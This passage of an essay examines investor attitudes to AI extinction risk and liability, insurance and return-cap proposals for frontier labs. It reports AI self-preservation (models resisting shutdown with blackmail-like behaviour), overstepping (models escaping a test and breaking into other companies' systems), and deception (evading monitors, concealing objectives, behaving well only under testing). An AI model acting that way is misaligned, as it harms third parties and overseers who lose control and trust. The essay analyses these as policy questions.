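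The poll doesn't show whether managers think extinction is unlikely, because the question is about damage to markets and each manager names only one risk. A manager who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent could sensibly answer "bond yields", because a fund can respond to bond yields.

### Why a rising share price doesn't settle it

Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day. The buyers may still have taken the warnings about extinction seriously, because extinction would make cash as worthless as shares, so the risk doesn't change which of the two an investor should prefer.

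Suppose a share in an AI lab would be worth $100 if humanity survives. An investor who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent should be willing to pay the full $100, because if everyone died, the money would be as useless as the share. Now suppose the lab announces a model so powerful that the chance of extinction doubles to 10 percent, but the share would be worth $120 if humanity survives. The investor should now be willing to pay $120, even though extinction has become more likely.

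Danger can lower a price if buyers expect an accident they would survive or a law that limits sales. The lower price would reflect their fear of the accident or the law, but it still wouldn't reveal their view of extinction.

Interest rates might reveal more about whether investors fear extinction. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so a widespread fear of extinction should raise long-term interest rates, adjusted for inflation. The hope that AI will soon make everyone rich should also raise them, as should heavy borrowing to build data centers. Low rates would therefore suggest that savers expected neither extinction nor a boom, but high rates wouldn't show which of the three causes was responsible.

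### The case for going ahead

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz helped lead xAI's 2024 round, thinks the danger is imaginary. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that living things fight to survive because they evolved to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also complained that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis.

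The main worry doesn't require AI to be alive or to hate anyone, so Andreessen's argument that AI isn't alive doesn't address it. A system that is trying to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish the task if it is off. This was theoretical for many years, but Anthropic has now told investors that AI models, its own among them, have shown behavior resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down. It doesn't follow that AI will kill everyone, and Andreessen's demand for a test is still reasonable, but a model that recognizes a test may behave well until the test is over.

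In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen also wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and he described deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. Jones and Bostrom take the harm from delay seriously too, but they weigh it against the probability of extinction, which Andreessen treats as roughly zero.

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early backer of OpenAI, accepts that AI could conceivably turn on humanity. But he has argued since 2023, including in his essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024), that people who dwell on extinction are worrying about the wrong thing, and that the greater danger by far is that China wins the race to develop AI and uses it to dominate the world. If he is right, America shouldn't stop developing AI unilaterally. But his argument gives no reason to oppose an agreement that China also kept, because such an agreement would largely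 remove the fear of losing the race.

### Investors who are afraid

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, has long feared human extinction from AI. He invested in DeepMind and Anthropic partly to talk to their founders about safety and partly to displace investors who cared less about it. By 2023 he had doubts about this strategy. He told Semafor that it was good to have a lab focused on safety, but that starting another lab also meant proliferation. That March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

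Tallinn could displace other investors only if Anthropic would have raised about the same amount without him. If his round let Anthropic start sooner or attract later investors more easily, his money also sped up the race. That is quite possible, because few investors were available to replace him in 2021.

Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, was another early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA* (2026). He thinks AI could wipe out humanity. In McIntyre's *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People* (2026), he argues that if people can build an intelligence that is smarter than they are and pursues its own goals, "the rest follows logically". He compared the situation to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and said the government might need to slow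 AI down. Bridgewater is still investing heavily in AI.

### Demands for harder questions

Angelo Calvello, a trustee of a police pension fund in Illinois, wants the institutions that invest in venture and private-equity funds to start asking about AI safety. In Institutional Investor in 2026, he pointed out that they already investigate many risks they can't see directly. They don't take a borrower's word for its finances, and before they put money behind a trading algorithm, they want to know how to switch it off. But he thinks hardly any of them ask a fund's manager whether it looked into an AI company's safety before investing.

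Many institutions have policies on "responsible AI", but these mostly concern bias, privacy and lost jobs. Calvello instead means the risk that a system does something its developers never intended and that they find out only afterwards. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organizations, two of which learned of it only when Anthropic told them. An outside investor has little chance of noticing such things if the labs' own safety staff could miss them.

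He suggests some questions to start with. Who outside the company can verify that its controls work? How quickly would the fund learn that one had failed? Does anyone have the authority to halt a product's release, and have they ever used it? He argues that a trustee who fails to ask may be breaching a legal duty to the fund's members, because that duty covers any foreseeable and material risk. He cites a petition as one sign that this risk is both. In it, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs warned that AI might soon advance faster than people can understand or control it.

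These are good questions, and asking them takes little effort. But Calvello doesn't count how many institutions already ask them, so "hardly any" is an informed impression. His argument rests on protecting the fund's money. By that standard, a lab that kills everyone costs the fund the same as a lab that goes bankrupt, and a trustee might reasonably spend more time on the more likely one. The questions would help with extinction mainly if the controls that stop a model from breaking into another company would also stop a model from killing everyone.

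### Four explanations for the calm

Investors may be calm because they don't believe in the danger, because they can't protect themselves against it, because they think the lab they fund reduces it, or because they are paid in a way that rewards ignoring it. One person can have several of these reasons, but each predicts something different.

| Reason for calm | What else we should see |
|---|---|
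| Disbelief | Investors who come to believe in the danger stop funding labs |
| No way to hedge | Frightened investors keep their shares but support rules that bind every lab |
| "Our lab makes it safer" | Investors pick careful labs, avoid careless ones and ask for proof |
| Pay | Investors become more cautious when their pay or their clients' demands change |

Disbelief explains Andreessen's position and perhaps Malek's. It doesn't explain every investor's, because Jensen believes in the danger and his firm keeps investing in AI. Weldon mentions another reason to doubt the warnings, that a lab about to sell shares has a motive to exaggerate its technology's power. But a researcher who resigns in protest isn't selling anything, and the investors Kedrosky described feared the warnings would cost them money.

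People can also accept a number without reacting to it. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagines a new kind of nuclear power that is cheap and abundant but has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within fifty years. He thinks most people would hold off on using it. They don't react that way to similar claims about AI because they judge a risk largely by the emotions it provokes, a habit psychologists call the affect heuristic. If that is right, a visible disaster would change investors' minds far more than another estimate from a researcher, even if the estimate were more informative. Jensen expects something like this, since he thinks AI will kill people before anyone brings it under control.

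The difficulty of hedging against extinction fits what fund managers did in the autumn. They sold technology shares when they feared a bubble, because selling protects a fund from a bubble, but they had no such reason to sell when researchers warned of extinction. The difficulty also fits Jensen's view that the government should step in. But being unable to hedge is only a reason not to sell. It doesn't justify giving a lab new money, which might increase the danger, and it doesn't explain why the question never comes up in Sarma's meetings, since investors still have reason to ask about a danger they can't escape.

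Some early backers probably thought their lab would make the world safer, and Tallinn said so. That is harder to believe of the big investors who came later. At least ten of them bought shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2026, and they can't have thought each was the safer of the two. They might have thought both were safer than a third developer, perhaps one in China. In that case, we would expect them to bargain for safety, but the conditions the largest backers have published mostly reward growth.

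Carried interest gives fund managers an obvious motive to play down the risk of extinction, but the evidence that it shapes their beliefs is weaker. Sarma and Singh, analysts who earn no carried interest, were no more alarmed than the investors. Anthropic's staff stood to gain from a high share price but warned the public anyway, although most of them kept their jobs.

A milder version of the pay explanation fits better. People in finance answer the questions their clients pay them to answer. A ratings analyst estimates whether a company will repay its debts, and a fund manager estimates what a company will sell for. Neither job requires a view on extinction, so many people in finance may not have one. That would explain why Sarma could dismiss the subject in a word without claiming that the danger was small.

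This version is also the easiest to test. If pension funds began asking Calvello's questions and managers soon gave detailed answers, that would suggest their earlier silence reflected what clients wanted more than what managers believed. An anonymous survey could also ask working fund managers, retired ones and pension fund trustees to estimate the probability of extinction. If the retired managers were much more worried than the working ones, pay would seem to explain much of the silence, whereas tiny estimates from all three groups would suggest that disbelief does.

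## Could liability, insurance or capped returns make investors bear the risk?

If fund managers give extinction little thought because it doesn't affect their earnings, lawmakers could try to change those earnings. Requiring them to pay damages after an extinction would be useless, since nobody would be left to collect. A rule can influence investors only by lowering the return they expect from a dangerous lab before an extinction happens.

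### Damages that nobody can pay

Courts discourage carelessness by making people pay for the harm they cause. This works badly on a company that can't pay, which lawyers call judgment-proof. If an accident has probability p and would cause harm H, a company with assets A expects to lose

p × min(H, A),

where min means the smaller of the two. Once H is greater than A, a worse accident costs the company nothing extra. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer, which therefore has no financial reason to care whether the death toll might be higher still.

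*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone could use AI to release a worse virus. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, less than 1 percent of that $16 trillion. Its shares were worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, but victims couldn't collect most of that because it depends on future profits that a company facing such a claim would never earn.

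Some proposals would make it easier to win a case against a lab. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, has drafted a model state law that would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was negligent or that its model was defective. Strict liability would make a lab more likely to owe damages, but wouldn't increase the amount it can pay.

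### Sending the bill to shareholders

After the asbestos producer Johns-Manville went bankrupt, most of its value went into a $1.7 billion trust for the people its products had harmed. By 1991 the trust had spent the money and settled only 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. Because of limited liability, the victims couldn't collect the rest from the shareholders.

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman argued that victims of a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue) should be able to collect from a company's shareholders. If the company couldn't pay all the damages, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall in proportion to the shares they own. In their example, a hotel fire leaves a shortfall of $200 million, and a rich investor with 5 percent of the hotel company owes $10 million. Under the stricter rule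 for business partners, the same investor could owe the full $200 million if the other owners had no money.

Shares change hands, so the law also has to specify which shareholders owe the money. Hansmann and Kraakman would choose whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims, or when managers learned that claims were very likely, if that came first. A venture fund that sold its shares before anyone knew of the danger would owe nothing, but the rule could still reduce its profit by lowering the price buyers would pay. If buyers see a 1 percent chance of a shortfall worth five times the company's value, they should pay about 5 percent less for the shares.

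Shareholder liability can lower an investor's return even before a catastrophe, if buyers of the shares take the danger seriously. But it does not make investors bear the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue them.

Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that damages would often exceed a listed company's value by more than about five times. At that multiple, someone with 5 percent of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000. They compared the risk to driving, which exposes people to unlimited liability but deters few of them. But if Anthropic caused $16 trillion of damage, the shortfall would be more than ten times its value at the offer price. The saver from the earlier example, with $1,000 of Anthropic shares in a $50,000 index fund, would owe about $10,600. Many people could pay that in an ordinary year, but such a disaster would probably also have reduced the rest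 of their savings, and they might have lost their jobs.

The best-known objection comes from Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, who predicted that shares in dangerous companies would move to investors whom courts can't reach, because they live abroad or own too little to be worth pursuing. Companies could also replace shares with convertible bonds, which lenders can later exchange for shares. Hansmann and Kraakman replied in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (1992) that courts could treat such bonds as shares when a company used them to escape liability, and that small investors would pay if those who refused also owed the cost of collection.

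They found foreign investors the hardest problem. They suggested requiring that perhaps 60 percent of the shareholders in a risky industry live in the United States, have substantial assets there, or live in countries that enforce American judgments, though they admitted that the figure was arbitrary. Frontier labs already have large investors from Singapore and the Gulf, so lawmakers would have to settle this question early.

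A further difficulty is that a venture fund's own investors, its limited partners, also have limited liability. Suppose a fund owns 2 percent of a lab that causes a shortfall of $80 billion. The fund owes $1.6 billion, but if its other holdings are worth only $900 million, the victims get $900 million and the limited partners owe nothing more. Hansmann and Kraakman would let courts hold a fund's investors liable if the fund existed only to avoid liability, but most venture funds have a legitimate purpose. To reach the pension funds that invest in them, a law would have to make limited partners liable as well. Pension funds would then have a strong reason to ask what their managers were buying.

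*Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki 2026) proposes instead that whoever controlled the company when it did wrong should be liable. Victims could usually bring a single lawsuit, and liable people who didn't pay could no longer do business in the United States. At Anthropic, this rule might reach the founders, who hold most of the general vote. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of the shares but have none of those votes, so they would probably owe nothing. Controller liability could make the people running a lab more careful without changing what most of its investors expect to earn.

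### Charging for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making labs pay for catastrophes that almost happened. If a small accident reveals that a developer was taking a much larger risk, a court could add punitive damages, an award on top of the victims' losses, to cover that risk while the developer can still pay.

Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that tricks and pressures people into taking part, and deceives the AI system monitoring it. The drug injures 100 people, at a cost of $100,000 each. A court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages. An investor who owned 2 percent of the developer would lose about $40 million, even though the catastrophe never happened.

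But the developer pays only if a near miss occurs and someone sues. If one such deployment in ten ended in a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The court would have to award $20 billion to make the developer bear the whole risk.

Including the risk of extinction in the award would raise it far beyond what any lab could pay. By Jones's measure of what Americans would pay for safety, a 0.2 percent risk of extinction costs them $6.8 trillion, more than four times Anthropic's value at the offer price. The judgment-proof problem therefore returns even though everyone has survived. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover a risk of only about 0.004 percentage points.

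American courts would also have to change their rules. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the actual harm, while the ratio here is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. He concedes that juries would struggle to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but points out that regulators have to make similar estimates, usually without an accident to learn from.

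The economist Robin Hanson avoids that estimate in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control. Hanson would set damages at

D = (M + H)F^N,

where H is the harm to victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent, pursuing goals of its own.
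- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

Suppose M is $10 million, H is $90 million and F is 2. Damages are $100 million if none of the signs contributed, $1.6 billion ($100 million × 2⁴) if four did, and $25.6 billion if all eight did. Because M applies even when there is no harm, a developer would still owe $2.56 billion ($10 million × 2⁸) for a close call to which all eight signs contributed.

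A court may find it easier to decide whether an AI deceived people than to estimate the chance that it would have caused a catastrophe. But the formula doubles the damages for each sign, with no evidence that this matches the increase in danger. One sign is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, which almost any frontier model has, so it would often count against a lab whatever precautions the lab had taken. A large penalty also gives a lab more reason to conceal a near miss, which may be easy when the victims don't know what happened.

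Hanson thinks extreme disaster is unlikely and wanted a policy that would cost little if he was right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is very likely, said of a worldwide version, "I could see it actually helping." Hanson would also require labs to carry insurance, because they might not be able to pay damages without it.

### Making labs pay for each other

Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, would increase the money available to victims. If a lab caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier labs would have to pay the rest. Each lab's share would depend on a measure of its riskiness, such as its computing power or its revenue from AI. Friedman based the idea on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers help pay a failed insurer's customers.

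Under shared liability, investors would owe nothing, because the labs would have to pay. But investors' shares could lose value because of an accident at a lab they had not backed. Suppose each of three labs has an independent 1 percent chance of an accident so costly that paying for it would bankrupt all three. Without shared liability, a fund with $10 million in each lab has an expected loss of $300,000 from such accidents. With shared liability, it has about a 3 percent chance of losing all $30 million, an expected loss of about $890,000. The increase would be the same if the fund had all $30 million in one lab.

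Shared liability thus turns firm-specific risk into systematic risk. Investors would have a reason to want every lab to be safe, and Friedman expects labs to monitor each other, share safety tools and perhaps form a joint insurance fund. The proposal includes an exemption from competition law to allow this cooperation.

A lab might take more risks if others will pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible lab has spent everything it has. Even so, sharing liability removes one reason for caution. At present, a lab that causes a disaster may go bankrupt while its rivals survive. If they would all go bankrupt together, a lab that expects a rival to have an accident anyway has less to gain from avoiding one itself. As in Tan's model, a cost that falls on everyone is a weak deterrent.

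The measure of riskiness also needs improvement, because computing power and revenue mostly reflect a lab's size. A careful large lab might pay more than a reckless small one. All the labs together would still struggle to pay $16 trillion.

### Why insurers can't spread one enormous loss

Suppose 10,000 households each have a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of a fire that does $300,000 of damage. An insurer can expect about ten fires a year and cover them by charging each household $300 a year, plus its own costs. If it has enough money to pay for twenty fires, it will run short about once in 600 years.

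Suppose a single AI catastrophe has the same one-in-a-thousand chance each year and would cost $3 trillion. The average cost is $3 billion a year, which a few rich labs could afford. But an insurer that collected $3 billion a year would need a thousand years to save up for the claim, and the catastrophe could happen in the first year. There are too few labs for the others' premiums to cover one lab's catastrophe.

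Nolan reported Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for such a loss. Anthropic also disclosed that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Insurance didn't fully pay for even a much smaller loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

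Partial insurance could still change how a lab behaves. Suppose a lab with $100 billion in assets has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a safety measure would halve that risk for $200 million a year. The lab can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. The measure would save its owners only $50 million of that, which gives them no financial reason to pay for it. If the law required $500 billion of insurance, the premium would be at least $500 million a year. Halving the risk would then save at least $250 million a year in premiums, which is more than the measure costs.

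Premiums reduce profits every year, whether or not an accident happens, so they reduce investors' returns. But a lab wouldn't buy this much insurance voluntarily, because most of it would cover damages that the lab couldn't pay anyway. LawAI similarly argues, in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear their costs unless the law also holds them liable.

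The premium also has to fall when a lab becomes safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm, given that insured people have less reason to be careful. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks or refuse to cover it. American car insurers jointly fund a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. But insurers competing for customers have set prices too low, and some have helped policyholders hide information.

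Trout concludes that insurance is most useful against rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. Unlike customers, outsiders can't put pressure on a company by no longer buying its product. Companies whose founders underestimate a danger may also grow faster than those whose founders take it seriously, and an insurance premium makes both kinds of company pay for the risk.

Trout recommends mandatory insurance for frontier AI labs, covering only catastrophes and preferably provided by a single specialist insurer that the labs own together. A lab couldn't use an insurer that it alone owned, because it would be insuring itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company didn't fund the research. He agrees that none of this is likely to happen unless governments require it.

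The amount of cover also matters. A LessWrong response to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, suggests that the most ambitious labs insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. That might restrain a small lab, but Anthropic already has more than $100 billion, so the insurance would mostly cover damages it could pay itself.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem when companies began to build nuclear power stations. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability for an accident and required them to buy insurance up to that limit, and the government took on part of the remaining risk. Since 1975, reactor operators have also had to contribute if an accident at any reactor costs more than its insurance covers, which is probably the closest precedent for shared residual liability.

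Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the nuclear insurance system worked well. Insurers pooled their money and sent engineers to inspect the nuclear plants. Members of the operators' own insurance company had to join an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspected plants. When managers at one company ignored the institute's warnings, it took those warnings to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

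Trout would apply a similar system to AI. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit well above what they could pay themselves, and they would have to insure up to that limit. He doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make them more careful, and expects that a limit that high would mainly lead them to build less AI, which someone worried about extinction might see as an advantage.

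Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because, he argues, engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make AI safe at every level of capability. A limit on liability would leave the public with the losses that most need preventing. The American nuclear record can't settle this argument. Reactors had strict government regulation as well as insurance, so it is hard to tell which made them safe, and no accident has been large enough to test the system fully.

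### Capping the winnings

Lawmakers or founders could also cap investors' returns. Venture investors are drawn to risky companies because they can lose only what they invest but can gain many times that amount, and a cap would limit those gains.

Suppose a lab can follow a cautious plan that is certain to return 8x, or a bold one with a 10 percent chance of 100x and a 90 percent chance of nothing.

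| Cap on returns | Cautious plan | Bold plan, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8x | 10x |
| 100x | 8x | 10x |
| 50x | 8x | 5x |
| 10x | 8x | 1x |

An investor who cares about the average return prefers the bold plan unless returns are capped below 80x, so a very high cap may not change that choice.

A cap can also make an investor care about extinction itself. Suppose an investor's shares have reached a cap of 10x, and the lab is considering a new model that would double its value but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Without the cap, the model would raise the investor's expected return from 10x to 19.8x (0.99 × 20). With the cap, it would lower the expected return to 9.9x, because the investor could lose money but not gain any. On a $10 million investment, the expected loss is only $1 million, so the investor might not object very strongly. An investor whose shares were still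 well below the cap would probably favor the model.

Under OpenAI's 2019 cap, the first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. Khosla Ventures' $50 million could therefore have become as much as $5 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

OpenAI's 100x cap left investors with most of their expected return. With the AngelList estimate of 1.3 for α, it would remove about 19 percent of the average return on a successful investment, and a 10x cap would remove about 39 percent. In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed the terms so that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap grows about sixfold in ten years.

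In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the caps and give everyone ordinary shares. Sam Altman told staff that the old structure had made sense when it looked like one company might dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. Investors had also pressed for a change. In March SoftBank had agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round, but the total could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

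In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed its cap on returns. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received about 26 percent of the shares, with a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It now gains from ordinary success as well as extraordinary success, but investors and staff keep most of the largest profits, which would have gone to the non-profit under the cap.

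A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars will struggle to cap returns when its rivals offer unlimited ones. A law that capped returns at every lab would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country. It would also affect founders and staff, who make more of the decisions that matter for safety than investors do. In Tan's model, sharing the prize between rivals slows the race for a similar reason.

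### From survivable accidents to extinction

The table compares how each tool could affect investors before a catastrophe and what it might do about extinction.

| Tool | Cost to investors beforehand | Effect on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder liability | Lower share prices | Indirect, through accidents that people survive |
| Near-miss damages | Awards that reduce the lab's value | Indirect, if near misses come first |
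| Shared residual liability | Less protection from owning several labs | Indirect, if labs make each other safer |
| Compulsory insurance | Premiums every year | Indirect, if insurers can recognize a safer lab |
| Capped returns | Loss of the largest gains | Weakens the reward for gambling, especially near the cap |

The first four measures act on disasters that leave someone to pay compensation and someone to collect it. They can still make extinction less likely if it would have the same causes as those disasters. For example, if a lab fixes whatever led its model to deceive people in a clinical trial, the same fix might stop a more capable model from deceiving people about something far more dangerous.

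Weil identifies two ways this could fail. Small accidents might be so rare that labs would have little reason to fear the damages. Or the cheapest way to prevent small accidents might do nothing to prevent large ones. For example, a lab could train a model until it stopped misbehaving noticeably, and end up with one that hides its misbehavior better. The lab would pay less in damages and premiums while the risk of extinction stayed the same or rose. Weil thinks neither problem is likely, but Anthropic has already told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives.

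An economic model by Chen also suggests that liability alone isn't enough. In that model, making developers pay damages greater than the harm caused by ordinary accidents can reduce the excessive use of autonomous AI. But when developers can do research aimed specifically at extreme risks, no liability rule produces the best outcome, and regulations that limit those risks can do better.

A government could impose such a limit by forbidding labs to train a model above a certain capability until independent testers had approved it. The limit would apply whether investors expected to make 2.5x or 100x, and whether or not they believed in the danger. The regulator would act before the lab built the model, so nobody would need to collect damages afterwards. Compulsory insurance could work similarly if a lab that couldn't find an insurer had to stop. Weil suggests such a rule for deploying potentially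 dangerous systems, although he would let a lab insure itself if its investors supplied enough capital.

Direct limits also have problems. Friedman points out that AI can change faster than regulators can write rules, and that labs generally know more about their models than officials do. Weil adds that labs have little reason to look for better safety methods once they comply with a fixed rule, whereas expecting to pay for their risks gives them a reason to keep looking. A government could use both limits and liability, but the danger would remain if it set the limit too high, and labs in other countries wouldn't have to obey the limit.
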